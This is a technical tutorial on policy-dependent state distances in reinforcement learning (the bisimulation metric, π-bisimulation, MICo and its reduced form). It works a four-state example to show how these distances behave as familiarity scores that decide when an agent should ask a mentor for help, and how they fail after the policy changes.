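# Policy-dependent state distances (π-bisimulation and MICo) when the policy changes

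## Decision processes, behavioural distances and familiarity

A behavioural distance measures how differently two situations turn out for an agent. Two camera images of the same road junction, one from noon and one from dusk, differ in nearly every pixel, but a behavioural distance puts them close together because braking or turning has the same results in both. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards, have mostly used such distances to treat many similar situations as one. Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, use the term "behavioral metrics" for all distances built from differences in immediate rewards and in the probabilities of what happens next. Some of these metrics compare two situations under every available action, while others, including the π-bisimulation metric and the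 MICo distance, compare them under one fixed way of behaving.

Such a distance could also help an agent decide whether it knows enough to act alone. If its present situation is close to one it has experienced, it can rely on that experience, and otherwise it can ask someone. How well this works depends on exactly what the distance compares, which requires some definitions to explain.

### Decision processes and values

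A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities P(s, a) over the next state, a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π is a rule that picks an action in each state, possibly at random.

The value V^π(s) is the expected sum of all rewards from state s onwards under policy π, where a reward t steps ahead counts only γ^t as much as a reward now. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on every step forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which comes to 10. The action value Q^π(s, a) is the value of taking action a once, whatever the policy would have done, and following π from then on:

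Q^π(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · (expected V^π of the next state)

The running example is an MDP with four states, x, y, g and h. It has two actions and no randomness, and γ = 0.9.

| State | Action a | Action b |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x | pays 0.5, stays in x | pays 0, leads to g |
| y | pays 0.5, stays in y | pays 0, leads to h |
| g | pays 1, stays in g | pays 1, stays in g |
| h | pays 0, stays in h | pays 0, stays in h |

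The agent's policy so far is "always a". It has tried a in both x and y, but b only in x. Under this policy, the good state g has value 10, the bad state h has value 0, and x and y each have value 0.5 × 10 = 5. In x, action b gives no immediate reward but leads to g, so its action value is 0.9 × 10 = 9. In y, b leads to h, and its action value is 0.

Greedy policy improvement is the standard way to improve a policy. It computes the action values under the current policy, then switches in every state to the action with the highest value. In a finite MDP, repeating this leads to an optimal policy, with value function V∗ and action values Q∗. One round is enough here. The improved policy takes b in x and still takes a in y, which gives V∗(x) = 9 and V∗(y) = 5.

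However, that calculation used the value of b in y, which the agent has never tried. If the agent carried the value of 9 over from x, it would take b in y and be stuck in h permanently, receiving 0 instead of 5. The two states look the same under every action the agent has tried in both, and their difference matters only when it takes a different action.

### From equivalence to distance

Bisimulation is the strictest sense in which two states can be alike. Computer scientists first developed it for concurrent processes, and Givan, Dean and Greig adapted it to MDPs with rewards in 2003. A bisimulation relation groups states into classes so that, for any two states in the same class, every action yields the same reward and has the same probability of leading into each class. Two states are bisimilar if some bisimulation relation puts them in the same class.

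One can find the classes by starting with all states in one group and splitting groups wherever a condition fails. In the four-state example, every action gives a reward of 1 in g and 0 in h, while in both x and y, action a gives 0.5 and b gives 0. Comparing rewards therefore produces the classes {x, y}, {g} and {h}. Comparing transitions then splits x from y, because b leads from x into {g} and from y into {h}, so no two of the four states are bisimilar. *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Castro, 2019) describes a case where the relation does merge states. A grid is paired with an exact copy of itself, and each move has an even chance of carrying the agent to the other layer. This doubles the number of states, but each cell and its copy are interchangeable for planning.

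A small change in transition probabilities can break exact equivalence between states. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012; first published in 2004) gives an example with a single action, in which a state v has a small positive reward and all other states have zero reward. Two of those other states, s and t, are bisimilar only if they reach v with exactly the same probability. If the probabilities differ in the fourth decimal place, s and t are no longer equivalent, though their values have hardly changed. People usually estimate transition probabilities from data, so exact agreement is very unlikely.

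To fix this, they replaced the yes-or-no relation with a pseudometric, a distance that is never negative, is the same in both directions, obeys the triangle inequality and is zero from any state to itself. Unlike a metric, a pseudometric also allows two different states to have distance zero. The literature mostly says "metric" anyway, and the names of the distances do too. The aim was a pseudometric that is zero exactly when two states are bisimilar and grows smoothly as their rewards and transitions become more different.

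The absolute difference measures how far apart two rewards are. Comparing transitions requires a distance between probability distributions over next states, and Ferns and later researchers use the Wasserstein distance, also known as the Kantorovich metric or earth mover's distance.

One distribution can be pictured as heaps of earth and the other as holes of the same total size. The Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to fill the holes, where the work of moving a unit of earth from one state to another equals the distance between the two states.

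Suppose states g and h lie 10 apart. One distribution puts probability 0.7 on g and 0.3 on h, and another puts 0.4 on g and 0.6 on h. A coupling, or transport plan, is a joint distribution over pairs of states whose marginals are these two distributions. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest expected distance between paired states that any coupling achieves. Here the best coupling moves a mass of 0.3 from g to h and leaves the rest in place, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.3 × 10 = 3. Drawing the two states independently is also a coupling, but it produces a mismatched pair with probability 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54, which gives an expected distance of 5.4.

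An equivalent definition uses the functions f on the states for which f(s) − f(t) never exceeds the distance from s to t. The distance between the two distributions is the largest difference such a function can have between its expected values under them. With f(g) = 10 and f(h) = 0, the expected values are 7 and 4, and the difference is again 3.

### The worst-case bisimulation metric

The original bisimulation metric puts the two comparisons together and takes the largest result over all actions. It names no policy, and "worst-case bisimulation metric" is a convenient label for it. In the scaling of Ferns, Castro and colleagues (2012), in *Methods for Computing State Similarity in Markov Decision Processes*, a paper that dates from 2006, with γ as the weight on the future, it is the solution d of

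d(s, t) = max over actions a of [ |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + γ · W(d)(P(s, a), P(t, a)) ]

where W(d) is the Wasserstein distance with d as the cost of transport. The unknown d stands on both sides, because how far apart two states are depends on how far apart their successors are. A function that satisfies an equation of this form is a fixed point. Here there is exactly one, and one can reach it by setting all distances to zero and applying the right-hand side again and again.

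Castro shows that when transitions are deterministic, the Wasserstein term is the distance between the two successors, so the example can be worked out without solving a transport problem. For g and h, every action gives d(g, h) = 1 + 0.9 · d(g, h), so d(g, h) = 10. For x and y, action a contributes 0.9 · d(x, y), since the rewards agree and both states stay where they are. Action b contributes 0.9 · d(g, h) = 9. The distance is the larger of the two contributions, so d(x, y) = 9. Iterating from zero gives 0, 0.9 and 1.71 for d(x, y) in the first three rounds, and the value then rises towards 9. After 44 rounds, every distance in the example is within 0.1 of its final value.

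The amount of computation grows quickly with randomness and more states. In the 2006 experiments, computing the exact distances took 41 seconds on a grid of 36 states at γ = 0.9, and the same program failed on a grid of 100. Computers are faster now, but exact computation still requires comparing all pairs of states, and learned approximations have replaced it in large problems.

The main theorem about the metric is a bound on optimal values:

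|V∗(s) − V∗(t)| ≤ d(s, t)

The proof is by induction on the same iteration. Values and distances all start at zero, where the bound holds trivially. If the bound holds after n rounds, the current value function is one of the functions f allowed in the second definition of the Wasserstein distance, so the expected next values from s and t differ by at most the Wasserstein term. Adding the difference in rewards and taking the largest total over actions gives the bound after n + 1 rounds. Ferns and colleagues state the bound with a weight c_R on rewards, often 1 − γ, which keeps all distances at or below 1. With that weight, x and y are 0.9 apart instead of 9, so a threshold on the distance can be interpreted only if the scale is known.

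In the example, the bound is loose, at 4 ≤ 9. A small distance guarantees similar values, but states that are far apart can also have similar values. Stopping the argument before the maximum over actions gives the bound |Q∗(s, a) − Q∗(t, a)| ≤ d(s, t) for every a, which is more useful to an agent considering a particular action. For action b in x and y, both sides equal 9, so the distance reflects the full difference in the value of b between the two states, although the agent has never tried b in y. However, the calculation used the true transitions, which such an agent does not have.

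### From a distance to a rule for asking

An agent with a record of its experience can score the familiarity of its present state by the distance to the nearest state in that record. A small score means the state is familiar. The usefulness of the score depends on which distance is chosen. Le Lan, Bellemare and Castro (2021), in *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning*, compare three candidates that show this. One isolates every state from every other, so nothing learnt in one state carries over to another, and every new state would be unfamiliar. Another puts all states at distance zero, so every state would be familiar. The third groups states by their long-term behaviour, and it is the only one of the three that could support a useful score.

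Bisimulation-type distances already serve as measures of novelty, though to encourage exploration rather than caution. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a policy-dependent one to reward an agent for exploring. It measures how far a state is from an average over a batch of experience, and the bonus depends on how that distance changes from one step to the next. An average suits exploration better than caution, because a state can be far from the average of everything the agent knows and still be close to one it knows well.

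A cautious agent would respond to novelty by deferring, which means handing the decision to a mentor or asking for help instead of acting. The simplest rule is to defer when the familiarity score exceeds a threshold. *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy* (Chernova and Veloso, 2014) describes an early version for a simulated driving task. The agent acts alone only if the nearest demonstrated state is close enough and the classifier that picks its actions is confident enough; otherwise it pauses and requests a demonstration. The distance is Euclidean, computed on the agent's state features, and the distance threshold is three times the average nearest-neighbour distance in the demonstrations.

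Keeping the distance test alongside the confidence test made sense. If the demonstrations form a ring around an empty region, many classifiers are most confident in the middle of the ring, far from any demonstration. The confidence test is still needed when the agent is near many demonstrations that show conflicting actions.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, give the threshold rule a formal guarantee in settings where some errors are beyond repair. Their algorithm works as follows:

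1. A default learning algorithm proposes an action for the present state.
2. The agent looks through the stored states in which the mentor chose that same action and finds the nearest.
3. If the distance exceeds a threshold ε, or no such state exists, the agent asks the mentor, does what the mentor does and stores the result.
4. Otherwise it goes ahead with the proposed action.

The guarantee rests on an assumption called local generalization. It says that, for some constant L, using the mentor's action from a state s′ in the present state s lowers the payoff by at most L times the distance between s and s′. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that an untried action could lead to paradise or to disaster, and an agent that learns only by trying cannot predict which. In the four-state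 example, g is the paradise and h is the disaster.

A lower threshold ε makes the agent safer but more reliant on asking questions. In the 2025 analysis, the bound on the agent's extra risk is proportional to ε, while one term in the bound on the number of questions grows as 1/ε^n, where n is the dimension of the state space. With two dimensions, halving ε halves the risk bound and quadruples that term.

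The theory does not specify how to obtain a suitable distance. The algorithm only needs to find the distance to the nearest stored state, and the proofs assume that Euclidean distance in some encoding of the agent's situation satisfies local generalization. Plaut and colleagues discuss spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray. If the cancer risk jumps at 3 mm, a naive encoding by size places two very different cases close together, and a better encoding would have to place them further apart. A behavioural distance is an obvious candidate because it is built from the consequences of actions.

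The score can fail in two ways. False familiarity is a low score for a state where the agent is about to do something whose consequences are unlike those it knows. A false alarm is a high score for a state where the agent already knows the consequences of what it is about to do. When the agent uses the score to decide whether to defer to a mentor, and errors can be irreversible, false familiarity is clearly more dangerous, but constant false alarms make the agent of little use to a busy mentor.

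If the agent is in y and proposes action b, its familiarity score is the distance from y to x, the only state in which it has tried b. Matching the action is not enough, because b has opposite results in the two states. Under the worst-case metric the score is 9, so the agent turns to its mentor if the threshold is below 9. But this metric also gives false alarms, because an action the agent does not intend to take can increase the distance between two states. Castro argued that such actions should be left out of the comparison, and proposed a version of the metric that depends on the agent's policy.

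The agent's policy so far has been "always a". Under this policy, states x and y give the same reward at every step and have the same value. They differ only in what happens after the agent takes b. If the policy is about to change, it is unclear which policy the distance between x and y should be based on.

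## The π-bisimulation metric and the MICo distance

The worst-case metric compares states under every action, including actions that no sensible agent would take. Castro gives an example with two states, where the good action is a in one and b in the other. The good action gives a reward of K on every step, so both states have an optimal value of 10K at γ = 0.9. Because the metric compares a with a and b with b, it compares the good action with a bad one both times and puts the states 10K apart. K can be any positive number, so the distance between two states with the same optimal value has no upper limit.

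The trouble comes partly from the maximum over actions and partly from the assumption that actions with the same label correspond. Castro points out that an earlier variant, lax bisimulation, solves the labelling problem by pairing an action in one state with a differently named action in the other, but it still takes the worst case over actions. His own solution leaves out the actions that the agent's policy never takes, which suits the many learning algorithms that keep one current policy and improve it gradually.

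### Comparing states under one policy

Let R^π(s) be the expected reward in state s when policy π picks the action, and let P^π(s) be the resulting distribution over next states. The evaluated policy, π, is the one whose rewards and transitions the distance compares.

Castro's π-bisimulation relation groups states into classes so that any two states in the same class have the same R^π and the same probability of moving into each class under P^π. The condition no longer involves individual actions, because fixing the policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, a random process without choices, and the relation compares the states of that chain.

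The π-bisimulation metric is the solution d^π of

d^π(s, t) = |R^π(s) − R^π(t)| + γ · W(d^π)(P^π(s), P^π(t))

As with the worst-case metric, there is exactly one solution, and the same iteration finds it. Two states are at distance zero exactly when they are π-bisimilar. The value bound also has a counterpart:

|V^π(s) − V^π(t)| ≤ d^π(s, t)

Castro proves this guarantee by the same induction as for the worst-case metric, but without the maximum over actions. The guarantee applies to V^π, the value of following the evaluated policy, not to the optimal value V∗.

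In the four-state example, "always a" gives a reward of 0.5 in both x and y and leaves the agent where it is. The equation becomes d^π(x, y) = 0 + 0.9 · d^π(x, y), whose only solution is 0. Under the worst-case metric, these states are 9 apart, but all of that distance comes from action b, which this policy never takes. The other distances are 5 from x or y to either g or h, and 10 between g and h. For every pair, the distance equals the difference in value, so the bound is tight.

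Kastner (2022) explains in the master's thesis *State similarity metrics in reinforcement learning* that neither kind of bisimilarity implies the other. The states x and y are π-bisimilar under "always a" without being bisimilar. States can also be bisimilar without being π-bisimilar. Suppose the example also contained x′, an exact copy of x, and the evaluated policy took a in x and b in x′. The worst-case distance between x and x′ would be 0, because every action does the same thing in both. Their π-bisimulation distance would be 0.5 + 0.9 · 5 = 5, because the policy stays in x but leaves x′ for g. Their values under this policy would be 5 and 9, so the worst-case metric does not bound value differences for non-optimal policies.

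An agent that has tried both actions in x knows everything about x′. But if x were the only state in its record, x′ would get a familiarity score of 5, a false alarm. The environment is the same in both states, so the distance measures only a difference in the agent's behaviour.

Ignoring action labels can cause errors in the other direction. For example, a version of y might have the action names swapped, so that b pays 0.5 and stays while a leads to h. If the policy takes a in x and b in this state, the two states are at distance 0. An agent that copies action a from x would end up in h. The asking rule of Plaut and colleagues borrows an action from a nearby stored state, so it would need a way to translate actions before it could use this distance.

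### Drawing the next states independently

The π-bisimulation metric removes the maximum over actions but keeps the Wasserstein distance, which requires solving a transport problem for every pair of states in every round. Castro, Kastner and colleagues (2021), in *MICo*, replaced this step with a much simpler one. The name stands for "Matching under Independent Couplings". Instead of looking for the best coupling of the two next-state distributions, the MICo distance draws the two next states independently and takes the expected distance between them:

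U^π(s, t) = |R^π(s) − R^π(t)| + γ · (expected U^π(s′, t′), with s′ drawn from P^π(s) and t′ drawn independently from P^π(t))

This equation also has exactly one solution, and applying it repeatedly converges to that solution from any starting point. When both next states are certain, there is only one coupling, so the MICo distance agrees with the π-bisimulation metric. Therefore U(x, y) = 0 under "always a" as well.

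Suppose two copies of the environment run side by side under the same policy, one starting in s and the other in t, with actions and transitions sampled independently. The MICo distance between s and t is the expected discounted sum of the absolute differences between the expected rewards R^π of the two current states at each step. Castro and colleagues formalize this by constructing a second MDP whose states are pairs of states from the first. The reward for a pair (s, t) is |R^π(s) − R^π(t)|, and the MICo distance is the value function of this second MDP. Computing the distance is therefore policy evaluation, so the standard methods and proofs apply.

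The MICo distance also bounds the value difference: |V^π(s) − V^π(t)| ≤ U^π(s, t). The difference between the two expected next values is the average of V^π(s′) − V^π(t′) over independently drawn pairs. Moving the absolute value inside the average cannot make the result smaller, and the rest of the induction is the same as before. The MICo distance is also never smaller than the π-bisimulation metric, because the independent coupling is one of the couplings over which the Wasserstein distance takes its minimum. Therefore, |V^π(s) − V^π(t)| ≤ d^π(s, t) ≤ U^π(s, t) for any two states.

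Castro and colleagues compare the cost of computing the distances exactly in an MDP with |S| states and |A| actions:

| Distance | Work per round, in practice |
| --- | --- |
| Worst-case bisimulation metric | \|S\|⁵ · \|A\| |
| π-bisimulation metric | \|S\|⁵ |
| MICo distance | \|S\|⁴ |

All three need the same number of rounds to reach a given accuracy, since every round shrinks the remaining error by a factor of γ. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, the MICo distance takes about a ten-thousandth of the work of the worst-case metric. The figure for MICo is an overestimate, because each round can be computed as two matrix multiplications, which reduces its work to |S|³.

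An agent that does not know the transition probabilities has to estimate the distance from experience, and here the independent draws help even more. Suppose the agent has recorded one transition from s, with reward r and next state s′, and another from t, with reward q and next state t′. It can move its current estimate of U(s, t) a small step towards

|r − q| + γ · U(s′, t′)

Two separately observed transitions form an independent draw, so they give an estimate of the second term that is correct on average. The Wasserstein distance requires the best coupling, which cannot be found from single pairs of observations, and sample-based estimates of the distance are generally biased. Castro and colleagues prove that the MICo estimates converge if the agent keeps updating every pair of states, the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate and rewards depend only on the state.

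The condition on rewards matters when the policy is random. Suppose the agent takes b 10% of the time in both x and y. The expected reward is 0.45 in both states, so the first term of the definition is 0. In the samples, however, one reward is sometimes 0.5 while the other is 0, so the average absolute difference is 0.09. Estimates for x and y would converge to about 5.07 instead of the true MICo distance, 4.74. When rewards depend on the action, Castro and colleagues suggest comparing state-action pairs instead of states.

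### Distance from a state to itself

The same 10% policy shows the most unusual property of the MICo distance. Under this policy, x stays put with probability 0.9 and moves to g with probability 0.1, while y stays put with probability 0.9 and moves to h with probability 0.1. The distances to g and h have to come first:

- U(x, g) = 0.55 + 0.9 · 0.9 · U(x, g), which gives 2.89.
- U(x, h) = 0.45 + 0.9 · (0.9 · U(x, h) + 0.1 · 10), which gives 7.11.
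- U(y, g) = 0.55 + 0.9 · (0.9 · U(y, g) + 0.1 · 10), which gives 7.63.

Two independent copies starting in x and y both stay with probability 0.81. With probability 0.09 only y's copy moves, with probability 0.09 only x's copy moves, and with probability 0.01 both do. Therefore

U(x, y) = 0.9 · (0.81 · U(x, y) + 0.09 · 7.11 + 0.09 · 7.63 + 0.01 · 10) ≈ 4.74

The values under this policy are 7.11 for x and 2.37 for y, so the value difference is also 4.74. It equals the MICo distance because the copy that starts in x never has a lower expected reward than the copy that starts in y, so taking absolute values changes nothing. The π-bisimulation distance lies between the value difference and the MICo distance, so it must be 4.74 as well.

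Applying the same equation to x and x gives something that no ordinary distance allows. Two independent copies that both start in x can separate, with one moving to g while the other stays:

U(x, x) = 0.9 · (0.81 · U(x, x) + 0.18 · 2.89) ≈ 1.73

Similarly, U(y, y) ≈ 1.42. The π-bisimulation metric gives 0 in both cases, because the best coupling pairs each next state with itself.

Castro and colleagues call a distance of this kind a diffuse metric. It is non-negative, symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality, but a point may lie at a positive distance from itself. An older, similar notion, the partial metric, requires every point to be at least as close to itself as to any other point. The MICo distance does not meet even this requirement. If we add a state u to the example that gives a reward of 0.5 and leads to g, h or x with equal probability, and return to "always a", two copies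 starting in u often end up in different places, and U(u, u) = 4. The distance from u to x is only 3, because x lies halfway between g and h. A search for the state nearest to u would therefore return x even if u itself were in the record.

Kastner describes self-distance as measuring how dispersed the next states are. Castro and colleagues write that it is zero exactly when the chain starting from the state is deterministic. The one exception is that it is also zero when every state a random move can reach yields the same rewards forever. Kastner adds that the MICo distance equals the π-bisimulation metric whenever the environment is deterministic, but the policy must be deterministic too. The four-state environment has no randomness, so the self-distance of 1.73 comes entirely from the agent's exploration.

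This is a problem for a familiarity score, because exploration usually decreases during training. The following table shows how the distances change with how often the agent takes b in x and y. The last column gives the reduced distance, which subtracts half of each state's self-distance.

| Share of b | U(x, x) | U(x, y) | Reduced distance from x to y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.73 | 4.74 | 3.16 |
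| 1% | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.13 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the agent asks for help whenever its score is above 1. While it explores 10% of the time, it asks every time it is in x, even after a thousand visits, because the nearest recorded state is x itself, at a distance of 1.73. When exploration drops to 1%, the score falls to 0.70 and the agent stops asking, although it has learnt nothing new about x. The distance from y to x also falls below the threshold, from 4.74 to 0.83, even though b still leads to h from y and to g from x.

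Randomness in the environment causes a similar problem that never goes away. If a state leads to a coin flip between good and bad outcomes, its self-distance stays large however well the agent knows the odds, because self-distance measures how unpredictable the rewards are under the policy, not how little experience the agent has. Asking a mentor may still be sensible there because the stakes are high, even though the state is familiar.

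### Subtracting the self-distances

The obvious repair is to subtract the self-distances. The reduced MICo distance, which Castro and colleagues write as ΠU^π, is

ΠU^π(s, t) = U^π(s, t) − ½ · U^π(s, s) − ½ · U^π(t, t)

The reduced distance from any state to itself is zero. Castro and colleagues made this choice because a neural network represents each state as a list of numbers, and the usual distances between such lists are also zero from any list to itself. When they used MICo as a training loss, the reduced distance determined how far apart the network placed two states.

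Subtracting the self-distances breaks the value bound. For x and y under the 10% policy, the reduced distance is 4.74 − ½ · (1.73 + 1.42) ≈ 3.16, but the values still differ by 4.74. The full set of distances under this policy is as follows:

| Pair | Value difference | MICo distance | Reduced MICo distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x and y | 4.74 | 4.74 | 3.16 |
| x and g | 2.89 | 2.89 | 2.03 |
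| x and h | 7.11 | 7.11 | 6.24 |
| y and g | 7.63 | 7.63 | 6.92 |
| y and h | 2.37 | 2.37 | 1.66 |
| g and h | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The reduced distance is too small for every pair that includes x or y, the two states where the policy is random.

Castro and colleagues prove that this can happen with an even smaller example, which has one action and two states, here called "on" and "off". "On" gives a reward of 1 and has an even chance of staying on or switching off. "Off" gives a reward of 0 and never switches back. With γ = 0.9, the values are 1.82 and 0, and the MICo distance between the states is also 1.82. The self-distance of "on" is 1.06, so the reduced distance is 1.29, which is less than the difference in values.

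Castro and colleagues tested how often the bound fails in practice on Garnet MDPs, a standard family of randomly generated problems. For every state and action, the generator picks the number of possible next states, from one to all of them, then picks the states and random probabilities for them, and draws a reward between 0 and 1. For each MDP, Castro and colleagues sampled 100 random policies and averaged the distance minus the value difference over all pairs of states. In Kastner's version of the test, the MDPs had between 2 and 20 states. The reduced distance was still above the value difference on average, and was closer to it than either the π-bisimulation metric or the full MICo distance.

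The three averages had to rank in this order, because the reduced distance is never larger than the π-bisimulation metric, which is never larger than the MICo distance. The averages also include each state paired with itself, where the value difference is 0 and only the MICo distance can be positive. In an MDP with two states, these make up half of all pairs. The informative result is that the average for the reduced distance stayed above zero.

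An average above zero is weak support for using the reduced distance to decide when to ask for help. False familiarity arises from individual pairs where the distance is too small, and the average can be above zero despite them because the distance is too large for many other pairs. Mistakes are also easier to recover from in Garnet MDPs, where most actions can lead to many different states and an agent rarely gets stuck. In the four-state example, the danger is that h has no exit.

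### The kernel account

The 2021 paper left some basic questions about the reduced distance open, including whether it could be negative. Castro, Kastner and colleagues (2023), in *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes*, answered several of them by measuring how similar two states are instead of how different. With rewards between −1 and 1, their similarity k^π solves

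k^π(s, t) = 1 − ½ · |R^π(s) − R^π(t)| + γ · (expected k^π(s′, t′), drawn independently)

This function is a positive definite kernel, so we can map each state to a point in some vector space where k^π(s, t) is the inner product of the points for s and t. The squared distance between these points is k^π(s, s) + k^π(t, t) − 2 · k^π(s, t), which Castro and colleagues prove equals the reduced MICo distance. The reduced MICo distance is therefore never negative.

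The result also shows that the reduced distance can be represented in Euclidean space, the kind of space that neural networks use. An MDP with |S| states needs at most |S| dimensions for squared Euclidean distances to match the reduced distance exactly. Far fewer dimensions are enough if some error is acceptable. For n distinguishable states and a relative error of at most δ, 8 · log(n)/δ² dimensions are enough, which is about 295 for 10,000 states and an error of up to 50%. Castro and colleagues leave open whether bisimulation metrics can be represented in a similar way. The Euclidean representation is a practical advantage for a familiarity score, because nearest-neighbour search in Euclidean space is well understood.

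Squared distances have drawbacks, however. They can violate the triangle inequality, as they do in the table above. The reduced distance from x to h is 6.24, which is more than the 4.82 total of the distances from x to y (3.16) and from y to h (1.66). An agent therefore cannot conclude that x and h are close just because each is close to y. Squared distances also shrink faster as two states become more alike. When exploration falls from 10% to 1%, the MICo distance between x and y falls by a factor of about 6, and the reduced distance falls by a factor of about 24.

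The 2023 paper also proposes a replacement for the lost value bound, in which the value difference is at most the reduced distance plus a term for random rewards. This term is half the total of two sums, one for each state. Each sum compares two runs from the state that share their first n steps and then separate for a single step. It adds up the expected difference between their rewards after that step, discounted by γ^n, over all n. As stated, the bound is too small because it omits the later reward differences that result from the separation. In the on-off example, the reduced distance of 1.29 plus the extra term of 0.45 gives 1.74, which is less than the value difference of 1.82.

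A simpler version in the same paper adds √2 · σ/(1 − γ), where σ² is the largest variance of the next state's reward anywhere in the MDP. This version fails when randomness affects rewards only after the next state. Suppose a state s has reward 0 and leads with equal probability to one of two further states. Both also have reward 0, but one leads to g and the other to h. The next state's reward is always certain, so σ = 0 and the added term is 0. The value of s is 4.05 and the value of h is 0, but the reduced distance between them is about 2.03.

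Substituting the definition of the reduced distance into the MICo bound shows that the value difference is at most the reduced distance plus half the sum of the two self-distances. Guaranteeing a bound on the value difference therefore requires keeping track of the self-distances.

The reduced distance can also be 0 between states that behave differently. Because the two copies run independently, the MICo distance depends only on the distribution of rewards at each time step, taken separately. For example, s can be compared with a state s′ that pays 0 and leads to a single further state, which also pays 0 and then leads to g or h with equal probability. From both s and s′, the agent receives 0 twice and then either 1 forever or 0 forever, with equal probability. The reduced distance between them is 0, while the π-bisimulation distance is 4.05. From s, the outcome is decided after the first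 step, so an agent that could recognise the state leading to h would have one step left to ask for help, whereas from s′ it would have no such warning.

Castro and colleagues repeated the Garnet test on about 17,000 random MDPs, recording the worst pair as well as the average. The reduced distance was again closest to the value difference on average, but fell below it in the worst cases. The largest shortfall grew roughly in proportion to the standard deviation of the rewards. They conclude that such shortfalls are uncommon in practice. This is reassuring for learning a representation, but a rule for asking must also work in the worst cases, which get worse as the environment becomes more random.

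### Distances between the two

Kemertas and Jepson (2022), in *Approximate Policy Iteration with Bisimulation Metrics*, show that a continuous range of distances connects the best coupling to the independent coupling. They use Sinkhorn distances, which take the coupling with the smallest expected distance among those close enough to independent. A coupling is close enough if its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the independent coupling, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, is at most 1/ζ, where ζ is a parameter. When ζ is small, every coupling is allowed and the result is the π-bisimulation metric. As ζ grows, fewer couplings are allowed, and in the limit only the independent one remains, which gives the MICo distance.

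Each ζ has exactly one fixed point. The distances never decrease as ζ grows, because a larger ζ leaves fewer couplings to minimize over. The main reason to choose an intermediate ζ is to reduce computation. Comparing two distributions takes on the order of |S|³ · log |S| steps for the exact Wasserstein distance and |S|² · log |S| for a Sinkhorn distance, and graphics processors can compute Sinkhorn distances for many pairs at once.

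A moderate value of ζ also avoids positive self-distances in mildly random states. A state has self-distance zero if the allowed couplings include the one that pairs every next state with itself. The divergence of that coupling from independence equals the entropy of the next-state distribution. For x under the 10% policy, the entropy is about 0.33, so the self-distance stays at 0 until ζ exceeds about 3.1. At such values of ζ, the agent would not treat x as unfamiliar merely because it explores there, though states with more randomness would still have a positive self-distance.

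Kemertas and Jepson tested how much the choice matters on artificial MDPs whose 200 states form 20 groups of interchangeable states. Their algorithm computes a distance for the current policy, merges states that are close together, estimates values for the merged states and then improves the policy. Moving towards the MICo end made almost no difference to how quickly the policies improved, but it made the distances less accurate as estimates of value differences, and the algorithm divided the states into more groups than necessary. When they allowed only 30 groups, the gap in performance between the settings widened as the transitions became more random.

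If a familiarity score uses a fixed threshold, the larger distances at the MICo end would lead to more requests for help. This increase depends on randomness, so it doesn't occur under "always a", the case that matters most in the four-state example. Under that policy, each state has only one possible successor, so there is only one way to couple the successors of x and y, and the distance between x and y is zero throughout the range.

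## What closeness under the old policy says after the policy improves

Under "always a", x and y are at distance zero by every policy-dependent distance described so far. An agent that knows x well and finds itself in y could therefore argue that it doesn't need help:

1. Under the current policy π, y is close to the known state x.
2. So following π from y is worth about as much as following it from x.
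3. The agent will follow π.
4. So the agent can act in y without a mentor.

The second step is the value bound, which Castro proved for the π-bisimulation metric and which also holds for the MICo distance. At distance zero, the bound implies that the two states have exactly the same value under the old policy. If the agent has measured the distance correctly, the argument works as long as the agent keeps taking a and a value of 5 is good enough.

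The third premise fails once the agent improves its policy. When π is deterministic, V^π(s) is the action value of the action that π takes in s. Closeness under "always a" therefore limits the difference between Q^π(x, a) and Q^π(y, a), but not the difference between Q^π(x, b) = 9 and Q^π(y, b) = 0. Greedy improvement also uses the values of b, because it picks the action with the highest value in each state.

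Castro argues for leaving out unused actions, and he has in mind algorithms that improve their policy step by step. But improving a policy means choosing actions that it did not choose before, so the distance can leave out actions that the improved policy takes. Castro also accepts that worst-case comparisons are desirable for some purposes, such as guaranteeing safe behaviour.

### The four-state example after improvement

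Suppose the agent adopts b only in x, where it pays. Then x gives no immediate reward and leads to g, while y still gives 0.5 and leads back to itself. The distance from y to g is 5, as before, so

d(x, y) = |0 − 0.5| + 0.9 · 5 = 5

This is the optimal policy, and y keeps its value of 5. Greedy improvement never lowers any state's value if the action values it uses are correct.

The outcome is worse if x and y share a representation. When a behavioural distance shapes a neural network's representation of the states, the policy often picks its action from that representation alone. Two states at distance zero get the same representation, so the policy has to treat them alike. If experience from x makes b look better than a, the agent takes b in y as well. The distance becomes

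d(x, y) = 0 + 0.9 · d(g, h) = 0.9 · 10 = 9

and the value of y falls from 5 to 0. The following table gives all the distances under the three policies. With no randomness involved, they are the same for the π-bisimulation metric and the MICo distance.

| | Always a | b in x only | b in x and y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distance x to y | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Distance x to g | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Distance x to h | 5 | 9 | 9 |
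| Distance y to g | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Distance y to h | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Distance g to h | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Value of x | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| Value of y | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Copying b to y is a case of false familiarity. The score is 0 when the agent decides to switch, and reaches 9 only under the policy that leads it into h. In most reinforcement learning experiments, the agent could recover because it starts again after each episode. It would enter h once, the new data would separate x from y, and the next round of improvement would restore a in y. In the four-state example, h has no exit, so the agent is already stuck there by the time the correction comes.

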